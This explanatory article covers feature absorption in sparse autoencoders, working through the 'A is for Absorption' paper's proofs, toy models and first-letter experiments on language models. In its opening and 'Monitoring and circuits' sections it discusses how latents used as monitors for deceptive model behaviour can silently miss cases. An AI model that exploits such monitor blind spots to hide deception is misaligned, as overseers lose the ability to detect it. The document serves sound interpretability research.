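# James Wilken-Smith's work on feature absorption in sparse autoencoders

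## The paper, its authors and what a sparse autoencoder does

James Wilken-Smith is one of four equal first authors of a paper on a fault in sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can name. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a part that seems to detect words beginning with S but does not fire on "short". Another part, specific to "short", fires instead and supplies the information that the word starts with S. The authors call this feature absorption, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

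They worry about engineers relying on one part of a sparse autoencoder to monitor a model for deceptive or biased behaviour, because that part needs to fire every time the behaviour occurs. If it fires on most examples but not all, the engineers may trust it and never learn which ones it misses.

### Authors and versions

London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs, a programme for people who want to move into technical AI safety jobs, hosted the project in 2024. Participants work full time and in person in teams of four, and each team writes an academic paper with a supervisor. Joseph Bloom supervised the team of David Chanin, Wilken-Smith, Tomáš Dulka and Hardik Bhatnagar. Bloom also wrote SAELens, the software library the team used to train its own sparse autoencoders. Bloom now heads model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Joseph Bloom*, a profile published by MATS,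 a separate research training programme that Bloom once attended.

Wilken-Smith's only affiliation on the paper is LASR Labs, while Chanin's include University College London. The paper appears to be Wilken-Smith's only public work in this field. Readers can't tell from the paper what each equal contributor did, so its arguments have to be credited to the group.

The preprint came out on 22 September 2024, and Chanin and colleagues revised it three times in the next eight days. A version went to a workshop on interpretable AI at that year's NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. NeurIPS also has a 2024 entry for *A is for Absorption* under a different subtitle, ending "in Spelling Tasks". LASR Labs reports that all five of the programme's 2024 papers got into NeurIPS workshops. In 2025 the main conference accepted a revised paper, with Satvik Golechha as a sixth author, and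 the organisers chose it for an oral presentation, which only a small fraction of accepted papers get. It opened the *Oral 4A Language Model 2* session on 4 December 2025.

In the 2024 text, the authors only suspected that absorption arises because a common feature always accompanies a rarer one, and they expected that somebody could reproduce it in a toy model. They listed as limitations that they had tested only one language model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, and one type of autoencoder. The 2025 revision includes such a toy model, an analytical proof that absorption lowers the training loss in the toy setting, and tests on autoencoders for two more language models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In new appendices, the authors defend the thresholds in their measure of absorption and set out looser variants of it.

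The wording of the abstracts changed with the evidence. In the workshop abstract, Chanin and colleagues called absorption a problem "related to promoting sparsity in the presence of co-occurring features". In the conference version of *A is for Absorption*, they stated that optimising for sparsity causes absorption whenever the underlying features form a hierarchy.

In 2024, the authors hoped for examples of feature absorption unrelated to spelling, but all their 2025 experiments on language models still use the first letter of a word.

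### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Here, "neuron" means one position in that list. Collecting the text that raises a neuron's value usually reveals little about the model, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

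The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations. Under this hypothesis, the activation of a word that starts with S includes a component in the "starts with S" direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for far more if the directions can overlap slightly. Researchers call it superposition when a model represents more than n concepts this way.

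The smallest case has two neurons and three concepts. The three arrows can point 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's value then changes with all three concepts, so no single label fits it. Someone who knows the arrows can still tell which concept is present if only one is. If all three are present, the arrows sum to zero, and the activation is the same as with none. Real models have far more dimensions and much smaller overlaps, but the problem is the same. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, and "sparse" in this literature refers to that condition.

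There is some evidence that real models are like this. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore found that openly available language models show strong superposition. Their paper was in the same NeurIPS session as the absorption paper.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the arrows without knowing them in advance. Researchers train it on a very large number of activations from one place in the model. It takes in an activation a and computes two things:

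f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Its output f has one entry for each latent, or hidden unit of the SAE, and there are many more latents than numbers in a. W_enc is a matrix of weights and b_enc is a list of constants. The function σ is usually a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, or a variant such as JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero. A latent fires when its entry in f is above zero. The second line is the decoder, which uses the latents that fired to build â, a reconstruction of the original activation.

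Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, typically of this form:

loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total activity of the latents, and the coefficient λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Some SAEs instead limit the number of active latents directly. For both kinds, researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on an input. One SAE that matters later in the paper has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so well under one percent of its latents are active on a typical token.

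The loss does not measure whether a person can understand the latents. Researchers hope that the sparsest accurate code will also be the one whose latents match the model's own features, meaning the human-interpretable concepts it represents. Absorption is a case where this hope fails, because the SAE can make its code sparser by leaving a latent off where its feature is present.

This is possible because the encoder and decoder can differ. Each latent has its own row in W_enc, which determines when it fires, and its own column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training sets the two separately. A latent's encoder row can fire on "starts with S, except the word *short*" while its decoder column adds the plain "starts with S" direction. Anyone who inspected only the decoder would miss the exception and conclude that the SAE had found the feature perfectly.

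Most of the SAEs in the study came from Gemma Scope, a collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models and released publicly. Chanin and colleagues used the full set of SAEs with roughly 16,000 and 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the running activation to which each layer adds its output. These JumpReLU SAEs come in many levels of sparsity, so the team could check whether a better setting would remove the fault.

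They used SAELens to train their own SAEs, which included tiny ones for the toy models and larger ones for the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each Qwen and Llama SAE on 500 million tokens, with an L1 coefficient of 2.5, on a single GPU. The Qwen SAEs ended with an L0 between 25 and 50 and explained 77 to 83 percent of the variance in the activations. The Llama SAEs varied more, with an L0 between 27 and 110 and 74 to 89 percent of the variance explained. These were working SAEs of moderate quality, though there were few of them compared with the Gemma Scope set.

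### Checking what a latent tracks

The authors chose first letters because they needed to know the right answer for every example to tell whether a latent missed any. Anyone can list which tokens start with S, so the authors could score a latent as a classifier.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and that a latent fires on 50 tokens, of which 45 start with S. Its precision, the share of its firings that are correct, is 45/50 or 0.90. Its recall, the share of S-tokens it fires on, is 45/100 or 0.45. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.60. A latent that fired on all 1,000 tokens would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of 0.18. The authors used F1 as their main score because many of the SAEs had an extreme value on one of the two measures. Absorption lowers recall because the latent fails to fire on some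 S-tokens, even if all its firings are correct.

A low score might just mean that the model does not represent the first letter clearly. A linear probe tests for this. The probe is a simple classifier, here logistic regression, trained on the model's activations with the correct labels. Training finds one direction in activation space, and the probe classifies a token by how far its activation extends along that direction. If the probe succeeds on the 20 percent of tokens that the authors held out of training, the information is present in linear form, and an SAE could in principle have found it.

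The probe's direction also helps to find the main latent, the one that best tracks the feature. The authors measured the cosine similarity between the probe's direction and each latent's encoder direction, then took the latent with the highest score. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In most cases one or two latents stood out clearly from the thousands of others.

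Probes have a well-known weakness. A probe can find information that the model never uses. To see whether a latent matters to what the model does, the authors used ablation: they set the latent to zero and watched the output change. The procedure starts with a prompt that asks for a token's first letter, after a few worked examples. The researcher runs the token's activation through the SAE and adds back the SAE's reconstruction error, so that inserting the SAE changes nothing by itself. Then the researcher switches off one latent at a time and recomputes this quantity:

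m = (logit of the correct letter) − (mean logit of the 25 other letters)

A logit is the raw score the model gives to a possible next token. If the correct letter scores 12 and the others average 4, m is 12 − 4 = 8. If switching off a latent lowers the correct letter's score to 9 without changing the others, m falls to 5, so the latent accounted for 3 points of the model's preference for the right answer. The authors also tried subtracting the highest-scoring wrong letter instead of the average, and their absorption results had nearly the same shape.

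All of this treats one latent at a time, but a feature may be spread across several. To study groups of latents, the authors used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes with access to only k latents. They trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty on its weights, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and then trained an ordinary probe on those. They repeated this for every k from 1 to 15. If F1 rises sharply when the probe gets one more latent, that latent carries a substantial part of the feature.

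The letter L showed such a jump in one Gemma Scope SAE on the model's first layer, where F1 rose by about 0.08 between k = 1 and k = 2 and by less than 0.01 at each later step. The reason was clear from the text that activated the two latents: one fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens starting with a capital "L". The letter N showed no jump. The authors count any rise above 0.03 as a split, and report that any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

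This is feature splitting, which researchers had known about since 2023. One latent in a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one, as "math" might become "algebra" and "geometry". Chanin and colleagues do not consider it a fault in itself. Both L latents are easy to identify and describe, and whether a single "starts with L" latent or a pair is preferable depends on the purpose.

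A latent for the word "short" covers so few of the tokens starting with S that adding it to a probe would barely change F1. The "starts with S" latent still looks like a detector for the whole letter.

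## Theory and toy models: why training for sparsity causes absorption

If the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can activate one latent instead of two, which lowers its sparsity penalty without making its reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues proved this for a simple case and trained tiny SAEs to see whether they learn to combine the features this way.

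### The proof

Take a parent feature f₁ ("starts with S") and a child feature f₂ ("short"). Both are directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. The child never occurs without the parent, so an input can contain f₁ alone, f₁ + f₂, or neither. Let p₁₀ be the probability of the parent alone and p₁₁ the probability of both.

Two latents handle this pair. Their weights depend on a number δ between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the parent's direction the child's latent takes over:

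| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (parent's) | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| 2 (child's) | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, each latent tracks one feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete. The encoder uses a ReLU and no added constants, which gives three cases:

- When the input is f₁, the first latent's activation is 1 and the second's is 0. The decoder returns f₁.
- When the input is f₁ + f₂, the first latent's activation is (f₁ − δf₂)·(f₁ + f₂) = 1 − δ, and the second's is 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.
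- When neither feature is present, both latents are off and the decoder returns zero.

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ, and only the sparsity penalty can favour one value over another. The total activity is 1 when the parent occurs alone and (1 − δ) + 1 = 2 − δ when both features occur, which gives an average of

sparsity cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sparsity penalty falls as δ rises, provided that the child feature ever occurs. Training to lower the loss therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the parent's latent has zero activation on "short". The coefficient λ multiplies the whole penalty, so a smaller λ weakens this push but doesn't reverse it.

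In the toy models described below, the parent occurs on 25 percent of inputs and the child on 5 percent, so p₁₁ = 0.05 and p₁₀ = 0.20. Full absorption lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.20 = 0.25.

### Is absorption the best solution?

Part of that saving comes from the length of the column f₂ + δf₁, which is √(1 + δ²), or 1.41 at full absorption. A latent with a longer column can fire less strongly for the same output, so without some limit on column length, an SAE could shrink its penalty towards zero just by lengthening every column. Researchers often fix the columns at length 1 to prevent this.

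The proof does not cover columns of equal length. Dividing the second column by √(1 + δ²) and multiplying its latent's activation by the same amount makes the lengths equal and changes the sparsity loss to p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀. This still falls throughout the range from δ = 0 to δ = 1. With the toy rates, it falls from 0.30 to about 0.27, a little over half of the reduction without rescaling.

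A bigger limitation is that the proof compares solutions within only one family. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion assumes the SAE "learns or is constrained to these forms" of the weights. A solution outside this family might have a lower loss, so the proof does not show that the best solution overall involves absorption.

For two features on their own, a geometric argument fills this gap. If every column has length 1 and there are no added constants, reaching a point at distance r from zero takes a total activity of at least r, because a straight line is the shortest route. Full absorption achieves this minimum for both f₁, at distance 1, and f₁ + f₂, at distance 1.41, so no other perfect reconstruction can use less total activity. With many features, though, every combination would need less total activity if it had its own latent, and the SAE has too few latents for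 that.

Till (February 2024) raised this wider problem before the absorption paper. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, Till argued that the sparsity penalty favors latents that represent common combinations of features. Till's example has three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. The SAE may use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the pair, leaving feature 3 unrepresented. This lowers the total loss if the reduction in the sparsity penalty on the pair exceeds the added reconstruction error on feature 3. As in the proof, the encoder needs negative weights to keep the first two latents off when the pair occurs.

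Till thought that this explained feature splitting. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose could be a combination of two features, "the" and "mathematical prose", and a wider SAE could represent finer combinations, such as "the" in topology. A wider SAE might therefore still not find the rare features, because its new latents could represent more combinations instead. Till's argument doesn't require a hierarchy, but a hierarchy makes the trade easier. A child feature never occurs without its parent, so two latents cover every case without the SAE losing a third feature.

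Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, has a more general result. Dorrell asked what must be true of any set of latents that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, with columns of length 1 and no assumptions about how the data arose. One of the conditions applies to pairs of latents, A and B:

1. Take B's activations on the inputs where A is off.
2. Subtract B's average activation over all inputs, and divide by that average.
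3. The cosine similarity of the two decoder columns, with its sign reversed, must lie within the range of the resulting numbers.

Suppose B is a "labrador" latent that fires only when A, a "dog" latent, also fires. B is then zero whenever A is off, so step 2 gives only −1. The cosine similarity has to be 1, so the two columns point the same way and the latents are duplicates. An optimal dictionary (the set of decoder columns) therefore can't have separate "dog" and "labrador" latents if the second fires only with the first.

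Absorption avoids this, because "dog but not labrador" and "labrador" never fire together. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of feature splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others".

This is better evidence that an SAE can't keep a strict hierarchy intact than the original proof, because it applies to every optimum rather than one family of weights. But the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so it rules out the solution people want without predicting which alternative an SAE will learn. It also leaves out the encoder, and a real SAE's encoder may not be able to produce the ideal activations. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of the condition among about 14 million pairs of latents on the SAE's training dataset, but did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

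### Training tiny SAEs

Chanin and colleagues used toy models to test whether training produces the absorbing solution. They created four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred in 25 percent of inputs and the others in 5 percent each, always with magnitude 1. Each input was the sum of the features present. They trained an SAE with four latents, enough for one per feature, on 100 million of these inputs.

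When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. Absorption would have made reconstruction worse, because feature 1 usually occurred without feature 0, and a latent carrying both directions would have added feature 0 to inputs that did not contain it.

The team then made one change, so that feature 1 occurred only when feature 0 did, though still on 5 percent of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder column, but its encoder changed so that the latent no longer fired when feature 1 was present. The decoder column for feature 1 now pointed towards the sum of features 0 and 1. The SAE still learned features 2 and 3 perfectly. Since the number of latents and the frequency of each feature stayed the same, the hierarchy must have caused the change.

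Members of the team first published these experiments in October 2024 in an online post, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, which gives individual activations for the strict hierarchy. When both features were present, the latent for feature 0 had an activation of zero and the absorbing latent had an activation of 1.42, very close to the √2 that columns of length 1 would require.

The post also includes a version with superposition, in which ten features share nine dimensions and the cosine similarity between each pair has a magnitude of roughly 0.1. Absorption still occurred, so it does not require the features to be orthogonal, even though the proof assumes they are.

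### Partial absorption

An absorbing latent adds the parent and child directions in a fixed ratio. That works well if both features always have magnitude 1, but real features probably vary in strength. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the parent's magnitude vary, with a spread of 0.1 (which they call a variance in the paper and a standard deviation in the post). In another experiment, they kept the magnitudes fixed and loosened the hierarchy, so that the parent was absent in 5 percent of the child's occurrences.

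These are sample inputs from the paper, with the strict hierarchy and the higher-penalty run taken from the post:

| Experiment | Parent present | Child present | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict hierarchy, fixed magnitudes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Parent's magnitude varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| Parent's magnitude varies | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 95% co-occurrence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
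| 95% co-occurrence | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 95% co-occurrence, higher L1 penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 95% co-occurrence, higher L1 penalty | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.70 |

The second row shows what the authors call partial absorption. The parent's latent still fires, but at 0.22 instead of about 1. They explain that the child's latent supplies most of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent adds the rest.

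The numbers fit that explanation. If the child's latent has a column of length 1 and supplies one unit of the child's direction at an activation of 1.27, it must also supply √(1.27² − 1), or about 0.78, units of the parent's direction, which leaves 0.22 missing. When the parent's magnitude drops to 0.75, nothing is missing and the parent's latent switches off.

With 95 percent co-occurrence, the same calculation gives the child's latent only about 0.32 of the parent's direction. Even that much causes an error on inputs with the child alone, where the SAE's reconstruction contains about 0.29 units of the absent parent.

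Raising the L1 coefficient from 0.005 to 0.02 turned partial absorption into full absorption. When a child feature then appeared without its parent, the SAE reconstructed it as roughly half child and half parent. This produced a large error on those rare inputs but reduced activity on common ones.

Dorrell's condition would not have predicted either result, because it allows a child that sometimes occurs alone to have its own latent. Absorption can therefore happen outside strict hierarchies, but it is less clear how far outside. In the post, the authors expect absorption "any time features co-occur", and they note that almost any statement of the form "X is Y" implies co-occurrence. But 95 percent is close to a strict hierarchy, and they did not report experiments with weaker links.

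### Absorption without an L1 penalty

The proof relies on the L1 penalty, which rewards every small increase in δ. A BatchTopK SAE instead keeps only the k × B largest activations in a batch of B inputs, so k latents fire per input on average. Under this rule, only full absorption frees a place for another activation, because a latent that is still weakly active takes up a place.

Chanin and colleagues tested this with 12 features at right angles. The parent occurred on 40 percent of inputs, the child on 60 percent of those, and each of the other ten features on 15 percent. They set k to 2 and again found clear absorption. (The figure's caption says k = 12, but with 12 features that limit would never force the SAE to leave one out.)

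The frequencies show why it happened. An SAE with one latent per feature would need an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 10 × 0.15 = 2.14 active latents per input, slightly more than its limit of 2. With absorption, it uses one fewer latent whenever the child occurs, which lowers the average to 1.90 and lets the SAE represent everything within the limit.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

In all these experiments, absorption depends on a latent having an encoder row that differs from its decoder column, so the team tried tying the two, forcing them to be the same. A latent that uses plain f₁ for both has to fire whenever f₁ is present, including when the child feature is also present. Tied SAEs learned the correct features in both the four-feature model and the ten-feature model with superposition, although their reconstructions in the ten-feature model were no longer perfect.

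The fix did not carry over well to a language model. *Broken Latents*, a follow-up post from December 2024, reports that tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still seemed to suffer from absorption or something like it. Further toy-model experiments in the post showed that tying fails when the SAE has fewer latents than there are true features. The two numbers were equal in the earlier toy models, but nobody can ensure that for a language model because its features are unknown.

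### Does training reach the optimum?

An argument about the lowest possible loss predicts what an SAE will learn only if training gets close to that loss. Training got close in the four-feature models, but it may not in larger ones. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, including up to 128 parent–child pairs. The best solution for a single pair merges the two features into one latent, as the geometry above implies. None of the 200 SAEs contained a merged latent, and none recovered all the true features.

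These SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but most of their latents didn't match any single feature. In most settings, a typical feature's closest latent had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it, while Plascencia required 0.95 for a match. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing.

This is a fair reason not to treat the proof as a prediction, but it is weaker evidence about the SAEs that researchers use on language models. Between 23 and 48 percent of the latents in Plascencia's SAEs were active on an average input, compared with under one percent in the Gemma Scope SAE mentioned earlier. The child features also appeared in only about one input in a thousand, so merging them would have done little to increase sparsity.

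Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) suggest in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training may get stuck in absorption. They study partial minima, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce the loss, though changing both might. In their example, one latent fires for Border Collies and another for golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds. They prove that if an encoder can group all the breeds under one "dog" latent, it can also split one breed off in this way. They connect such patterns to another of their theorems, which guarantees partial minima for a broad class of groupings.

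In the original account, Chanin and colleagues argue that the absorbing solution has a lower loss than the correct one, so better training would make absorption more likely. Tang and colleagues argue that training gets stuck in absorbing solutions whose loss is higher than the best solution's, so better training might escape them. The toy results favour the original account, at least for small SAEs, because absorption grew when the sparsity penalty rose. Tang and colleagues' main loss can't capture that effect because it measures only reconstruction error, with no sparsity penalty. Their theorem shows that an absorbing pattern is possible, but not how often training ends in one.

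### Another meaning of "absorption"

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, give a formula for when absorption should occur, but by "absorption" they mean that child features such as "apple", "banana" and "pear" collapse into a single "fruit" direction. The parent's latent survives and the children's latents disappear. Chanin and colleagues use the word for cases where the child's latent fires in place of the parent's.

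The formula compares the loss for two ways to represent k children that are present at once. Each child is the shared parent direction plus a part of its own with length α, and every active latent adds λ to the loss. With one latent per child, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is λk. With only a parent latent, the reconstruction leaves out the children's own parts, so the loss is λ + α²k. The parent latent gives the lower loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For three children with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375.

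Zhang and colleagues separate the two meanings themselves and say that their theorem does not predict the arbitrary gaps described in the 2024 paper. They attribute those gaps to the L1 penalty, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the BatchTopK experiment. Their formula also could not apply to the spelling example, because it requires at least two children at once, and a token that is the word "short" can't also be another word.

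## Tests on language models: latents that miss what they seem to detect

Chanin and colleagues chose the features in their toy models, but nobody has a full list of the features in a real language model. They therefore needed at least one feature that they could check on every example. They used first letters, which give a known correct answer for any token made of English letters and form hierarchies with individual words, as the theory requires.

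### The spelling task

The main tests used Gemma-2-2B and more than 200 Gemma Scope SAEs, in both widths and from all 26 layers. The team kept only tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives solved examples for words such as "tartan" and "mirth", then ends with a line such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with D. The team applied the probe and the SAE to the activation at the "dog" token, not at the end of the prompt, where the model answers.

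Given ten solved examples, Gemma-2-2B usually names a token's first letter correctly however long the token is, although it gets worse at spelling out whole tokens as they get longer. So if a latent stays off on a word starting with S, the reason is unlikely to be that the model can't identify the first letter.

The team compared the SAE latents with the probes on the held-out 20 percent of tokens. They measured a latent's effect on the model's answer using the score m from earlier, which is the correct letter's lead over the average wrong letter.

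### Single latents against the probe

Chanin and colleagues picked 26 main latents from each SAE, one per letter, and found that no SAE matched the linear probe's F1. They got nearly identical results when they picked the latents with a k-sparse probe (k = 1) instead of cosine similarity, so the selection method wasn't the reason.

Sparse SAEs tended to have main latents with high precision and low recall, so they were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Less sparse SAEs, with a high L0, tended to have main latents with low precision and high recall. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half.

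The authors warn against treating these figures as the right settings, because the best L0 differed by letter. Rare letters such as Z had their highest F1 in the sparsest SAEs, while other letters did best at an L0 of around 30 to 50. An SAE has a single L0 for all the features it represents, so an engineer can't tune it for each one.

The team also tested whether changing the main latents would change the model's answer. They set the main latent for a word's real first letter to zero, and set the main latent for a random new letter to its average activation on words with that letter. In the best SAEs, on layers 7 to 9, this shifted much of the model's preference to the new letter on average. But the effect varied widely between tokens, from a complete change to none at all. The edits worked less well in the wider SAEs.

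Absorption would explain some of the failed edits, because setting a latent to zero has no effect if the latent is already off. The authors didn't test that explanation. Low recall could also have a more ordinary cause, such as a firing threshold that is too high, so they looked at individual misses.

### What happens on "short"

Their main example is latent 6510 in Google DeepMind's layer 3 SAE with an L0 of 59. The latent looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with a series of S-words, it fired on every one except "short". The probe can classify "short" correctly and the model can spell it, so the information about its first letter is present in the model.

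Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly. (The paper makes this comparison on the "short" token, where latent 6510 is off, so the authors presumably mean that latent's strength on other S-words.)

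These two differences cancel out. If both columns have length 1, each latent adds its activation times its cosine similarity to the "starts with S" direction. Let a be the activation of latent 6510 on an ordinary S-word:

latent 6510 on an ordinary S-word: a × 0.60 = 0.60a

latent 1085 on "short": 5a × 0.12 = 0.60a

The SAE's reconstruction of "short" therefore contains about as much of the letter's direction as its reconstruction of any other S-word.

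To see whether the model uses this direction, the team switched off the latents one at a time on the "short" token. Switching off latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6 points, while each of the others had an effect well below 0.5.

That result alone does not prove absorption. The model might use latent 1085 to recognise the word "short" and then work out the letter at a later layer, in which case the small overlap with the probe would be irrelevant. The team tested this by removing the probe's direction p from the latent's column d and then repeating the ablation:

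d′ = d − (d · p) p

At a cosine similarity of 0.12, this step removes only 0.12², or 1.4 percent, of the column's squared length. Switching off the remaining 98.6 percent had no significant effect on the model's answer, though it should have hurt the answer if the model worked out the letter from the word's identity. The model was instead getting the letter from the small "starts with S" component inside the latent for "short".

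A reader of the team's online summary asked how a "starts with S" latent could fire on most S-words and skip a few. Bloom suggested that the latent's encoder row could follow the "starts with S" direction and subtract the directions specific to "snake", "sun" and other exceptions, much like the encoder row in the proof. Bloom expected a space with so many dimensions to have room for this. Bloom also said that absorbing latents aren't always tied to one word, since one that fired on "assistance", and weakly on "help", had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H".

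### The absorption rate

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, accept the "short" experiment as evidence of absorption, but only for one latent in one SAE. To find out how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues needed a procedure that they could run on every letter in every SAE:

1. Find the main latents for the letter. Train k-sparse probes and add latents for as long as each new one raises F1 by more than 0.03.
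2. Collect the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of these main latents fires. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much m would fall if each latent were zero.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
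5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The first step prevents ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption. If an SAE has separate latents for lower-case and capital L, both are main latents, and a token counts as a miss only if neither fires. The third step approximates ablation with integrated gradients, a method that adds up how sensitive m is to a latent as its activation goes from a baseline to its actual value. Exact ablation would need a separate run of the model for each latent.

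Suppose the probe correctly classifies 500 tokens starting with S and the main latents miss 100 of them. If 40 of the misses pass the tests in step 4, the absorption rate is 40/500, or 8 percent. The other 60 misses remain unexplained, and the paper presents absorption as only a partial explanation for low recall.

The authors chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, and they give a range for each within which they expect similar results:

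| Threshold | Value | Suggested range | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in F1 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Recognise ordinary splitting |
| Cosine similarity with the probe | 0.025 | 0 to 0.05 | Discard latents without the letter's direction |
| Lead in ablation effect | 1.0 | 0.5 to 3.0 | Keep cases where one latent clearly dominates |

The cosine threshold is a weak test by itself. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so roughly one random direction in nine would pass it. The authors describe it as a quick filter that avoids unnecessary ablations, and most of the absorbing latents they found scored between 0.05 and 0.15. The required ablation lead is much harder to reach by chance. On "short", the lead was more than 5 points, so that example would pass at any threshold in the suggested range.

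Shi and colleagues point out that all three thresholds were set by hand, with no estimate of false positives. This casts more doubt on the exact rates than on whether absorption exists, because the "short" experiment doesn't depend on the thresholds.

### How common absorption is

Wider SAEs and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. Shi and colleagues reported that the highest mean rates were about 0.35. At that level, absorption alone keeps the main latents off on more than a third of the words that the probe classifies correctly.

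The toy models predict the link with sparsity. The link with width also makes sense, since a wider SAE has room for more latents that track single words, and each of these can absorb a letter. This is a problem for anyone hoping that larger SAEs will give a clearer picture of the model. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting size and sparsity can reduce absorption but is unlikely to remove it. But raising L0 also makes the main latents fire on more words that start with other letters.

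The rate showed no clear pattern across layers, but it varied widely between letters, even within the same SAE, so an average over 26 letters is a poor guide to any particular latent.

The team also found absorption in SAEs they trained on the early layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Most of these SAEs used an L1 penalty, but the Llama set included TopK SAEs, which don't use one. Absorption is therefore not limited to Gemma or to Gemma Scope's JumpReLU design. The team had too little computing power to train many of these SAEs, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the designs.

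### Where the measure fails

The absorption rate is meaningful only for layers 0 to 17 of Gemma-2-2B. A language model first gathers information about a word at that word's own position. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, then copy the relevant information to the position where the model will answer. The team replaced activations at different layers and positions on a sample spelling prompt and found that information about the first letter moves to the end of the prompt around layer 18. After that, switching off a latent at the word's own token, such as "dog", can't affect the answer, even if the latent has absorbed "starts with D".

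The authors believe that absorption continues in the last eight layers. The main latents there also do worse than the probe, which is consistent with that belief but could have other causes. A measure without ablation would work at every layer, but it would not show that the model uses the absorbed direction. The authors kept the stricter test because they wanted to prove that absorption exists.

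Even in the layers it covers, the measure probably undercounts absorption. It excludes cases where two or more latents share the absorbed direction, because no single latent then clearly stands out. It also excludes partial absorption, because it doesn't count a main latent that fires weakly as a miss. The team saw partial absorption in both the Gemma SAEs and the toy models. False positives would inflate the rate, but the ablation test is strict enough that undercounting is probably the larger error.

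### Monitoring and circuits

The high precision of latents in sparse SAEs makes the authors' worry about monitoring more serious. If a more specific latent has absorbed "deception" for one kind of lie, an alarm set on the main latent will miss that kind of lie, even though it will usually be right when it goes off.

Such gaps are hard to notice because researchers usually label a latent by looking at the snippets of text that activate it most strongly, as Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe. They can see from those snippets whether the latent fires on the wrong things, but not where it fails to fire. The team could list the words that first-letter latents missed, but a full list isn't possible for deception because nobody has a complete set of labels for it.

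Ehrenborg tried to get around this in *looking for feature absorption automatically*, an online post about finding absorption without labels. Ehrenborg searched for pairs of latents that have similar effects on the model's output but never fire on the same token, as "starts with S" and "short" would after absorption. The method did not work in practice. Some of the pairs were unrelated, and others fired together on a prompt that Ehrenborg made up, even though they had not done so in about a million prompts.

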